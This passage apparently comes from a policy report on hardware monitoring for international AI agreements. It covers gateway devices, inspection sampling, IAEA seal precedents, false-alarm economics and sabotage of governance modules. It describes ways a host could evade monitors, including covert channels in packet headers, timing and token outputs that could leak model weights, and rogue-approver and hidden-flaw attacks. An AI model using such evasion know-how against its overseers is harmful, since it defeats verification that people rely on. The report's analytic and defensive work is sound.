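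Cankaya aims for a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Commercial network taps exist, but no one has built the full system. Engineers have not yet tested whether the cross-checks survive a determined attack, or worked out how to install and power the equipment securely.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues designed for the edge of the data centre, handles only evidence collection. It hashes the content of everything that passes through it and alters the traffic to disrupt any messages the host might hide there.

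A host can freely set some fields in the header of each network message, so it could use them to encode a secret. The device overwrites those fields with random numbers that neither the host nor the verifier controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule, because the host could otherwise encode a secret in the time between them.

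The host has to store the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's data for 100,000 GPUs would take about 45,000 hard drives and cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They deliberately assume very wasteful storage, so the real cost could be much lower.

The AI model's answers are a larger weakness. Because of small rounding differences, a repeated computation may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the verifier has to allow some deviation. Within that margin, the host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues expect exactly reproducible computation to close most of this gap.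 They have not yet tested the device as a whole.

| | MIRI design | Secure Gateway Device |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Collecting evidence, challenging it and evaluating samples | Collecting evidence at the edge of the data centre |
| What the verifier receives | Hashes, and a verdict on each sample | Hashes only |
| What stays secret | Users' data, model outputs, the model and its code | The contents of the traffic |
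| What it can stop | No accelerator; it withholds a verdict if its computers disagree | No accelerator; it removes some hidden signals from the traffic |

### How many devices inspectors need to check

Inspectors cannot open every enclosure, so they take a random sample. Let *p* be the chance that they select any given device, and *n* the number of devices that the host has altered. Each altered device escapes selection with probability 1 − *p*. If the selections are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

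1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 1,000 altered devices and a sampling rate of one in a thousand, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give this result in a footnote about testing newly made devices, but they mislabel the formula as the probability of "none being sampled", which is actually about 37%.

| Altered devices | Chance of selecting at least one, at a sampling rate of 0.1% |
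|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Inspecting 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators means checking only 100 devices. Inspectors would probably catch a host that altered thousands of devices to train a forbidden model, but would almost certainly miss a host that altered a single device to steal a model. To have a 95% chance of finding that one device, they would have to check 95% of the fleet.

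The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. If they miss half, the 63% falls to 39%. Repeated inspections help, as long as the traces remain. With 100 altered devices, one inspection at the same rate has a 9.5% chance of selecting at least one, but twelve monthly inspections, each with a fresh sample, have a 70% chance. By then, the host may have had most of a year to use the altered devices.

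The same arithmetic applies to random challenges to recorded data. If 0.1% of the records are false, 1,000 challenges have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 3,200 have a 96% chance. The number of challenges needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. Computers can also check records far more cheaply than inspectors can open enclosures, which is a strong argument for combining seals with network taps.

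### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

The main precedent for a report-only system is monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, monitored 165 facilities remotely and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field. The seals and cameras give inspectors a record of what happened between visits, but they don't control the reactor. The operator can keep running it even if a seal is broken.

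IAEA equipment addresses several problems that a governance module would face. The agency houses its newer cameras in tamper-indicating containers with batteries that last for long periods without outside power. Some data reach the agency in real time, and inspectors review the rest on site. A newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, needs no battery or electronics. Its parts have unique etched patterns so that nobody can copy or replace them unnoticed, and inspectors can verify the seal in the field.

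Data centres could adopt parts of this approach quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of a site's perimeter and entrances would take less than two years to develop. It also recommends cameras inside, probably installed by international inspectors and aimed at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says IAEA-grade cameras would be ideal but are not commercially available. It suggests an off-the-shelf camera with a security chip and digital certificates, but could not confirm whether the camera adds the time and place to its footage.

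The comparison has limits. A cask of nuclear material can stay shut for years, while accelerators fail and need repair. A camera can show that nobody has moved an accelerator, but the verifier also needs attestations or network taps to tell which program it is running.

Nuclear monitoring also depends on the state's consent. Under the safeguards agreement described in *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the IAEA may attach seals or install its own surveillance equipment only if the parties have agreed to this in detailed supplementary arrangements. A state can also stop cooperating. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran stopped implementing its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal on 23 February 2021. The agency can lose access for other reasons too. It withdrew all its inspectors from Iran for their safety after military attacks on the country in June 2025. They had returned to many undamaged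 facilities by November, but the IAEA (2025) said restoring full inspections would need more engagement.

### Timely detection

The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. It calls this the conversion time. The agency also defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA gives these estimates in its safeguards glossary:

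| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds or unused mixed fuel containing these materials | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state already has the facilities and has tested the process. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Material that a state could convert in days needs more frequent checks than material that would take months to convert.

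A report about accelerators is also useful only if detecting the event, reaching a finding and acting on it together take less time than the cheater needs. A monthly inspection could leave the other parties several months to respond to a forbidden training run that takes six months. The same inspection would probably come too late if a data centre's most valuable model could be leaked in under three days. Even an instant alarm would help only if someone had the authority and the means to cut the connection that day.

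North Korea's case shows that early warning is not enough. In December 2002, it removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras on a reactor and a store of spent fuel containing plutonium at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. The agency made the breach public within days, well inside the one to three months it estimates are needed to convert plutonium in spent fuel for use in a weapon. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in February. Other governments had almost four years' warning but did not prevent North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. More than two decades after the breach, the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still listed being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

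## What do false alarms cost under each response?

A false alarm occurs when something innocent triggers a signal of tampering or of a rule violation. A tamper alarm in a data centre will usually be harder to interpret than North Korea's open removal of the IAEA's seals, because heat, wear and careless technicians can set off the same sensors as an attacker's drill. If the module only reports, a false alarm leads to an investigation. If it halts the accelerators, work is also lost, and if it destroys them, the host has to buy new ones.

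### Innocent causes

Suppliers of payment terminals and cryptographic security modules already deal with false alarms. According to Bank of America's *SP30 PIN Pad Tamper Error* (2025), a fall, a cracked shell, a removed screw, or extreme heat or cold can trigger a card reader's tamper lock. Eftpos Central, a terminal supplier, adds that a component sometimes fails with no obvious outside cause. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and sensor failure as tamper events for the security modules it covers, along with a low battery on one model.

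Designers can keep some of these causes from triggering false alarms. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a module that ignores vibration and lets technicians replace its fans and power supplies. *Tamper detection system* (Hafemann and Wade, 2018), a patent assigned to the payments company Square, proposes collecting data from a device's surroundings to learn which conditions trigger its sensors by accident.

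But greater tolerance makes a sensor easier to fool. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes this dilemma for enclosures that derive a key from their own wiring, where error correction has to correct for normal environmental changes without also hiding the effects of an attack. Arms-control researchers have a similar problem. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) compares a radiation detector in the field with a trusted copy, and warns that differences in their surroundings could cause false alarms.

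Rule checks can also raise false alarms. A software bug could miscount operations, or the module could misclassify a permitted scientific computation as a forbidden training run. Faulty chips also sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training at Meta, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. A verifier that repeats a computation and gets a different result could mistake such a fault for a lie about the workload.

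On existing devices, the consequences of a false alarm already depend on the response. The module in Thales' *Security in Operation* locks when it overheats or someone removes the card, and by default a security officer can clear the alarm. Entrust's module forces a factory reset, after which the operator can restore the keys from a backup. Adyen's *Tampered* tells merchants to replace the terminal. Replacing an enclosure full of accelerators would cost far more than replacing a card reader.

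### What the measured rates show

No proposal for a governance module includes a measured false-alarm rate, since no such module is in regular use. Petrie and Aarne say false alarms should be rare but give no figure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. Field rates for payment terminals and security modules are also hard to find.

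The best available measurements come from a laboratory test of radio sensing. For *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, researchers put the sensor in a desktop computer and had a robot insert a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions. With the computer's fan off, they set the alarm threshold at the largest disturbance measured without a needle. They then switched the fan on:

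| Set-up | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, reflective panel tuned to cancel its effect, original method for setting the threshold | 2.4% | 20% |

Even 2.4% is far too high for continuous monitoring. A sensor that took one reading a second would raise over 2,000 false alarms a day. The zero rates are not reassuring either, because the researchers chose those thresholds so that no reading without a needle would exceed them. A longer test might have produced needle-free readings above the thresholds.

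Failure rates for accelerators are much better documented. Failures are not false alarms, but many involve overheating, lost power or an unresponsive device, which a tamper circuit could mistake for tampering. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on a system of just over 1,600 newly installed accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and estimates a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000.

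| Source | Accelerator-hours per failure | Failures a day among 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| *SIGMA*, new hardware | 7,000 | 345 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 80 |
| Lablup | 39,000 | 61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs, assuming eight per server | 83,000 | 29 |

The sources define failure differently, so the comparison is rough. The high failure rate for new hardware matters most, because a governance module would be new. Faults were also concentrated in a few machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. If false alarms were similarly concentrated, replacing a few bad modules would prevent many of them.

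### A worked example

Suppose a host has 100,000 accelerators, eight to an enclosure, and each enclosure raises one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation. These figures are assumptions chosen to show the method. The fleet has 12,500 enclosures, so it would have

12,500 / 1,000 = 12.5 false alarms a year.

Each alarm stops eight accelerators, making 100 stopped accelerators a year.

Rental prices give a rough value for the lost time. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so stopping one enclosure for a day would cost 8 × 24 × $9.52, or about $1,800. For the older H100, the transaction price of $2.74 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives about $530. For permanent disablement, assume that each accelerator costs $40,000 to replace, or $320,000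 per enclosure. The yearly costs depend heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Alarms a year | Accelerators stopped | Cost of one-day halts (B200) | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 enclosure-years | 12.5 | 100 | $23,000 | $4 million |
| 1 per 100 enclosure-years | 125 | 1,000 | $230,000 | $40 million |
| 1 per 10 enclosure-years | 1,250 | 10,000 | $2.3 million | $400 million |

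At the lowest false-alarm rate, the host would barely notice the halts, because the same fleet would have about 22,000 ordinary failures a year at the failure rate Lablup measured. Replacing the 100 accelerators lost to permanent disablement would also be tolerable in a fleet worth $4 billion. But at one false alarm per ten enclosure-years, permanent disablement would destroy a tenth of the fleet every year.

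Repairs are likely to cause more false alarms than the sensors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2–5% a month, and many of those failures need repair by the vendor. If technicians had to open that share of the 12,500 enclosures, they would open 250 to 625 a month. A procedural mistake in one of every 1,000 openings would add three to eight false alarms a year.

### How one enclosure can stall a training run

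The rental price of eight accelerators doesn't account for how stopping them affects the rest of the job. In most large training runs, all the accelerators work in step and exchange results after each batch of data, so if one server stops, the others wait until the operators replace it and restart the job from its last saved state.

Salpekar and colleagues found that this recovery takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 GPUs. A false alarm in one enclosure could therefore cost

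100,000 × 10 / 60 = 16,700 accelerator-hours,

which is worth about $159,000 at the B200 price. That is 87 times the cost of leaving the enclosure itself idle for a day, and it excludes any work that the job has to repeat. If all 12.5 yearly alarms interrupted such a job, the stalls would cost about $2 million.

Training software can reduce the cost of a false alarm. Meta's newer method divides the accelerators into groups that each train a copy of the model. When one server fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues report that this cut the stall from ten minutes to three, which would lower the cost of each false alarm to about $48,000. A host could then tolerate more halts, but replacing destroyed accelerators would cost just as much as before.

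### When many alarms come at once

The average of 12.5 alarms a year assumes that they arrive one at a time. A failed cooling system could push thousands of enclosures past their temperature limits within an hour, and a faulty firmware update could affect every module that installs it. Stopping the whole fleet for a day would cost about $23 million in rental value, while destroying it would cost $4 billion at the assumed price.

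A software error can cause false alarms for many legitimate users at once, as happened with Microsoft's antipiracy service in August 2007. Staff accidentally installed unfinished code on the servers that checked whether copies of Windows were genuine. The servers then rejected valid copies, and affected computers running Windows Vista lost some features. Microsoft said the error affected fewer than 12,000 systems, and it fixed the problem by the next day. The company had designed the service to treat copies as genuine if its servers were unavailable, but that safeguard didn't help because the servers were still running and returning wrong results.

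An operating licence for accelerators could fail in the same way. A grace period would protect the host if the licensing server went offline, but perhaps not if the server wrongly revoked valid licences. Microsoft's customers could recover because the lockout was reversible.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a reliable sensor produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Keep the assumed rate of one false alarm per 1,000 enclosure-years, and suppose there is one real attack per 100,000 enclosure-years, which the sensor detects 95% of the time. Over 100,000 enclosure-years, the parties would see 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones. The share of real alarms is

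0.95 / (100 + 0.95) = 0.94%.

In the example fleet, false alarms would occur about once a month and genuine alarms about once every eight years. Responders should therefore expect to find a fault, unless other evidence points to an attack.

A halt may still be worthwhile if real attacks do enough damage. Let *f* be the rate of false alarms, *a* the rate of attacks and *d* the share of attacks that the sensor detects. Let *C* be the cost of a needless halt, and *B* the extra harm that a halt prevents in a real attack, compared with a report alone. Halting pays if

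*a* × *d* × *B* > *f* × *C*,

or, rearranged,

*B* / *C* > *f* / (*a* × *d*) = 0.001 / (0.00001 × 0.95) ≈ 105.

The halt must therefore prevent more than about 105 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Using the costs above:

| What a false alarm does | Cost of one false alarm | Extra harm a real response must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stops one enclosure for a day | $1,800 | $190,000 |
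| Also stalls a job on 100,000 accelerators for ten minutes | $160,000 | $17 million |
| Destroys the enclosure's accelerators and stalls the job | $480,000 | $50 million |

Preventing the theft of a leading AI model could plausibly be worth more than $50 million, but *B* includes only harm that a report would not have prevented. If a forbidden training run takes six months and inspectors can arrive within a week, an automatic halt prevents little additional harm. It also doesn't help if the intruder disables the module first or copies the model before the accelerators stop.

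The threshold is accurate only if the assumed rates are. It falls to about 11 if attacks are ten times as common as assumed, and rises to about 1,050 if false alarms are. A rival that deliberately set off alarms would raise it further. Rental prices understate *C* when the accelerators run a service that people depend on, such as a hospital's diagnostic system.

### What a second sensor changes

Suppose the module has two sensors, each with the error rates above, and halts the accelerators only if both detect something on the same day. If their errors are completely independent, two false alarms would coincide about once in 365 million enclosure-years. The module would still detect 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of attacks, and almost every halt would be a response to a real attack.

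Real sensors are unlikely to be that independent, since heat or a voltage surge could disturb both. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, raises the same issue in searching for hidden accelerators through their electricity use. One false alarm a day on each of about 200,000 US power lines would produce 6 million a month, and combining signals helps only if their false alarms are independent. For the module, even a small share of false alarms with a common cause makes a large difference:

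| Arrangement | False alarms per 100,000 enclosure-years | Attacks detected | Share of alarms that are real | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 95% | 0.9% | 105 |
| Either of two independent sensors can trigger a halt | 200 | 99.75% | 0.5% | 200 |
| Both must agree; 10% of false alarms affect both | 10 | 90% | 8% | 11 |
| Both must agree; 1% of false alarms affect both | 1 | 90% | 47% | 1.1 |

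Requiring a second sensor to agree with the first could make automatic halts much easier to justify, especially if the two work on different principles. But it also weakens security, because an intruder can prevent the halt by silencing either sensor. Letting each sensor trigger the response on its own, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, avoids this weakness but roughly doubles false alarms. The parties could use both rules, reporting an alarm from either sensor but halting only when both agree.

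### The cost of a false report

In the example, a report-only module would give the parties 12.5 alarms to investigate each year, and no accelerator would stop. Under shutdown, they would still have to investigate each alarm before restarting the accelerators or buying new ones, and destroying the hardware might ruin some of the evidence.

The investigation can be slow even when nobody suspects cheating. Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent data corruption, which Meta's engineers traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, the only symptom was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion parameters. The engineers had full access to the machines, which a rival's inspectors would not have. Meta's engineers built a tool that repeats identical training on a server and compares the results, and inspectors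 could use a similar tool to test whether a suspect machine is faulty.

Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling faults from cheating the attribution problem. A mismatched hash could come from a covert violation, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. If the parties routinely excuse mismatches, a cheater can pass off a violation as a malfunction, and the threat of detection deters less. But if the verifier treats every fault as deliberate, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya compares this with the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, when governments escalated on ambiguous technical evidence.

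In this example, a tolerant policy would make it easy for a host to hide tampering among false alarms. If false alarms occur independently at an average of 12.5 a year, the yearly total will typically vary by about 3.5 in either direction. If a host broke into three enclosures, the extra alarms would be hard to distinguish from this variation, and one break-in might be enough to steal a model. Under a policy that treated every alarm as cheating, however, an honest host would be accused about once a month.

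Cankaya's remedy has two parts. Before deployment, engineers would test the system to learn which false alarms it typically produces and why. The host and verifier would also agree on an investigation in which the host discloses more at each stage, until they can attribute the anomaly to either a technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the stages, but for an alarm from the enclosure wall they might look like this:

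1. Engineers compare the sensor readings with those of known faults.
2. The host hands over the enclosure's temperature, power and maintenance records.
3. Inspectors from both sides examine the wall for damage and test the sensor under the recorded conditions.
4. If the cause is still unclear, the host allows a wider check of the accelerators and what they ran.
5. The parties issue a finding by an agreed deadline.

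Such a procedure would make it harder for the host to dismiss a violation as a glitch, since it would have to give evidence of one. It would also protect an honest host from punishment over a single bad reading. The host may still resist the later stages, because each requires it to disclose more to a rival, and a malicious verifier could cause faults in order to demand that disclosure.

Some anomalies may never have a clear explanation, so the parties would also need a rule for those. They could, for example, replace the module and inspect that enclosure more often for a year. Cankaya asks what the procedure could borrow from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons agreements.

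## Could a rival trigger the shutdown on purpose?

An attacker can deliberately set off the same alarms that heat and careless technicians set off by accident. Stopping the accelerators only requires triggering the module, whereas cheating requires getting past its sensors or forging its signature. A faster and more thorough shutdown is more useful to a saboteur.

Petrie's security goals for embedded off-switches include preventing anyone from using the security blocks to stop legitimate work. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects kill switches altogether, calling them a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA sells the accelerators, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding such controls. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The match is imperfect because that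 chip gave the government a way to read encrypted communications, not to turn devices off. But the warning about single points of failure applies to any module that a single party, key or flaw can trigger.

### Four ways to stop someone else's accelerators

A spy or a bribed technician inside the data centre could damage an enclosure until its sensors react, which would stop the eight accelerators inside. Stopping a tenth of the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators would mean interfering with 1,250 enclosures, which guards would probably notice. A large training job is easier to disrupt. If each stopped enclosure stalls the job for ten minutes, 144 alarms a day, spaced ten minutes apart, would keep it from making any progress. An attack on shared cooling or power could also set off the sensors in thousands of enclosures at once.

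A hidden flaw could stop far more accelerators. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in building the module might plant a flaw that a particular signal or a timer activates. The flaw could introduce occasional errors that slow the rival's AI development, instead of causing an obvious outage. They compare this with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

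Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and imaging some of them in detail to catch flaws introduced in manufacturing. They would also distribute devices to customers at random, which would discourage sabotage because some of the compromised modules would probably end up in the saboteur's own data centres. But imaging only reveals devices that differ from the approved design, so it would miss a flaw in the design itself.

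Stealing a licence key and destroying it have opposite effects. A thief can sign licences for any accelerator that accepts the key, which defeats the off-switch rather than triggering it. Destroying every copy of the key stops all the accelerators that depend on it once their current licences run out. In Petrie's main design the stop would be permanent, because nobody can replace the public key wired into the chip. Cutting the connection that carries the licences also stops the accelerators when their licences run out, but only until someone restores the connection or delivers licences another way. Stolen keys for signing firmware updates would be more dangerous than stolen licence keys, since a thief with enough of them could issue an update that shuts the accelerators down.

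A state can also stop accelerators without breaking into anything, by refusing to sign a licence or update that needs its signature. The agreement may allow this, and the state can present the refusal as a safety concern. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states that are behind in AI could use such vetoes to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. But a legitimate veto would stop the host's accelerators just as sabotage would.

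| Route | What the attacker needs | Accelerators it could stop | When they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interference | Access to the site | Eight per enclosure, or thousands through shared cooling or power | At once |
| Hidden flaw | A role in building the module, or knowledge of the flaw | All those whose modules have the flaw | On a signal or at a preset time |
| Destroyed licence keys | Access to every copy of a required key | All those that depend on the key | When their licences run out |
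| Refusal to sign | A signature that the agreement requires | All those that need the signature | When their licences or updates expire |

The damage also depends on how the module responds. A fleet-wide halt costs the host the hardware's rental value for each day it lasts, while a hidden flaw that triggered permanent disablement across the fleet would destroy all the hardware. The separate tamper circuit that Petrie and colleagues propose would prevent a forged message from triggering that destruction, but it would not prevent a timer inside the circuit from doing so.

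### Escaping the rules and blocking everyone else

Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could combine cheating with a veto. In their basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign each update to the firmware that contains the rules. Updates expire after perhaps three months, and a module without a current update locks its accelerators. The unanimity rule is meant to prevent some states from imposing abusive rules on the others.

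The attack would go as follows:

1. One approver secretly finds a flaw that frees its own accelerators from the rules.
2. It uses the flaw across its fleet, then refuses to sign the next update.
3. The other states cannot loosen the rules on their own accelerators to catch up, because that also requires the rogue state's signature.
4. Their current updates expire and their modules lock, while the rogue state's accelerators keep running.

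The other states would have at most three months to respond, and could have as little as one day, because the rogue state can keep negotiating until the day before the updates expire.

The attack works best if the flaw is in software, since the rogue state could then free a large fleet quickly. Opening each enclosure by hand would be slow, and inspectors might discover it. Aarne and Petrie consider such a software flaw difficult to rule out. They conclude that the mere possibility of this disadvantage could make key states reject an agreement based on enforced rules. Under an agreement based on reports alone, a rogue state could still cheat, but it would have no signature to withhold, so the others could respond with all of their accelerators.

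### Which parts a rival can safely build

Two blocs that distrust each other could cooperate by each building parts of the module that guards the other's accelerators. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the secure enclosure. Each bloc would want the enclosures it builds to be as hard to open as possible, because they would guard the other bloc's accelerators. If bloc A built a secret weakness into bloc B's enclosures, it would need physical access to them to exploit it, and bloc B could keep bloc A's people out.

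They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor. The processor has to accept outside messages, such as licences and updates, so its designer might not need physical access to exploit a flaw. For example, a deliberate fault in the licence check could let bloc A restrict bloc B's accelerators in ways bloc B did not expect.

The case for a rival-built enclosure is strongest if the enclosure is only tamper-evident, because then it cannot shut anything down. In a tamper-responsive enclosure, a hidden timer could trigger the response without anyone from bloc A entering the building, so bloc B would have to inspect the enclosure's electronics about as closely as it would inspect a guarantee processor.

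Aarne and Petrie also suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs inside one another, so that an intruder has to defeat them all. But if each enclosure can disable the accelerator on its own, a saboteur needs a flaw in only one.

### Two processors or three

Redundant guarantee processors involve a similar trade-off. Suppose there is a 1% chance that any given processor fails or comes under an attacker's control, independently of the others. If two processors must agree before the accelerator can run, either of them can stop it. The chance that at least one is bad is

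1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

If three processors decide by majority, an attacker needs at least two of them. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%, or about 0.03%.

The table assumes that a bad processor can either block permitted work or approve forbidden work:

| Design | Chance that bad processors can stop the accelerator | Chance that they can approve forbidden work |
|---|---|---|
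| One processor | 1% | 1% |
| Two that must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three that must all agree | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Three that decide by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Compared with a single processor, requiring two processors to agree makes forbidden work 100 times less likely to get through but almost doubles the chance of an unwanted stop. Requiring a majority of three reduces both risks. With one set of processors in each of the example fleet's 12,500 enclosures, random faults would stop about 250 enclosures under the two-processor design and about four under the majority design. Redundancy also costs money. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which security overhead rises from 5% to 10%, which they hope would be acceptable.

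These figures assume that the processors fail independently. Using different manufacturers protects against a flaw that one factory introduces, but all three processors would still run the same instructions, so a mistake in those would affect them all. A 0.1% chance of such a shared flaw would raise the chance of losing the majority from 0.03% to about 0.13%. A shared flaw would also do more damage than random faults, which stop only a few enclosures, because an attacker who finds it can use it on every enclosure in the fleet.

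Rivalry between the suppliers undermines the calculation further. Suppose each of two blocs supplies one processor and a neutral party supplies the third. A cautious host should assume that its rival's processor is hostile. The attacker then needs only one of the other two, and the chance of that is 1.99%, the same as for a stop in the two-processor design with no known enemy. The neutral processor's output would settle the result whenever the blocs' processors disagreed, so both blocs would have to trust its maker, and a maker they both trust is hard to find.

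Using several designs can make sabotage easier. Petrie's mix of security block types keeps a flaw in one type from unlocking the whole chip, but any one type can also stop the chip. If there are three types, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw that makes it reject valid licences, the chance that at least one can stop the chip is 2.97%. Ansari counts the blocks' redundancy as their strength, and it does hinder an attacker who wants to bypass them, but it also gives a saboteur more types to attack.

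### What the defences cost

**Distributed keys and shared consent.** Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of licence keys in several places, so that an attacker cannot destroy them all. Each backup is another copy for a thief to target. Requiring several parties to sign protects against theft, but it gives each of them more power to obstruct. With five states, the number of signatures required determines how hard each attack is:

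| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence | States that must refuse to stop the accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep accelerators running, so they would stop only if every one of those states withheld its licence. This protects very well against sabotage. But if the host is one of those states, it can license itself, so the scheme restrains only states outside the group. Under the three-of-five rule, a host that can sign for itself needs two friendly states to keep its accelerators running, whether it is the victim of sabotage or has broken the agreement.

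If updates are decided by majority vote, a majority could also pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one state, without stealing a key or planting a flaw. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, which would bring back the danger of a rogue approver. As a partial compromise, they suggest requiring fewer signatures to change a setting within a fixed range than to replace the whole system. Petrie would also use separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen or destroyed key affects fewer accelerators, though the authoriser would have more keys to protect.

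A long licence gives the host time to repair a connection, recover a backup key or negotiate with a state that refuses to sign, but it delays enforcement by the same amount. Petrie and Aarne note that a host with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months, long enough to finish some forbidden training runs. They suggest delivering shorter licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that frequent renewals cannot carry secrets out of the data centre. The diode makes renewal less of a burden, but the host still has less time to react when someone refuses to sign.

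To prevent one approver from locking everyone's accelerators, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, or in the simplest version a single approver, extend the life of the current firmware. The others could then keep their accelerators running after a rogue state refused to sign an update. But they would still be bound by the old rules while the rogue state was bound by none, and they could not fix flaws in the old firmware.

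Extensions can help a cheater too. A state could publicly approve stricter rules, then secretly extend the old firmware for some of its own data centres. The modules there would have no way of knowing that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies:

- A majority of approvers could be required to sign each extension. With only three approvers, however, two could refuse together and make demands of the third.
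- Modules could attest to their firmware version. A state could still claim that some of its accelerators had been lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre.
- The approvers could keep their signing keys in secure devices that number every signature, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions. The details need further research.

The parties could leave out remote commands, including licences and forced updates. Petrie and colleagues describe a set-up that only verifies how the accelerators are used, perhaps along with commitments the owner has chosen to make. A rival would then have no signature to withhold and no licence key to destroy. A hidden timer could still stop the accelerators, and so could physical interference if the enclosure had a tamper response.

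The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes a similar US bill, which would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips remain in authorised locations. The bill explicitly rules out a kill switch, so the check can reveal that someone has moved a chip but cannot stop it from working there.

The main drawback of having no remote command is that the parties cannot remotely shut down accelerators that go missing. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might let some of its accelerators "go missing" and then use them in secret. If the accelerators need licences, the authoriser can refuse to renew the licences of the missing ones, which also helps an honest state show that a real loss is harmless. Without licences, missing accelerators work until they wear out. The parties also cannot force a host to install a security fix, so anyone who finds a flaw in the original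 firmware may still be able to exploit it.

### Sabotaging a module that only reports

If a module only reports tampering, a saboteur cannot use it to cause an outage directly, but can still make an honest host look guilty or destroy the evidence that would clear the host.

Provoking an alarm is the simplest method. A foreign agent who damages an enclosure leaves real signs of tampering, and inspectors may be unable to tell whether the host ordered the damage. Cameras and maintenance records might identify who did it, but not who sent that person. A saboteur could also provoke many alarms to hide a single theft. If inspectors can resolve two cases a week, 100 provoked alarms would take them almost a year, and the theft might be near the end of the queue.

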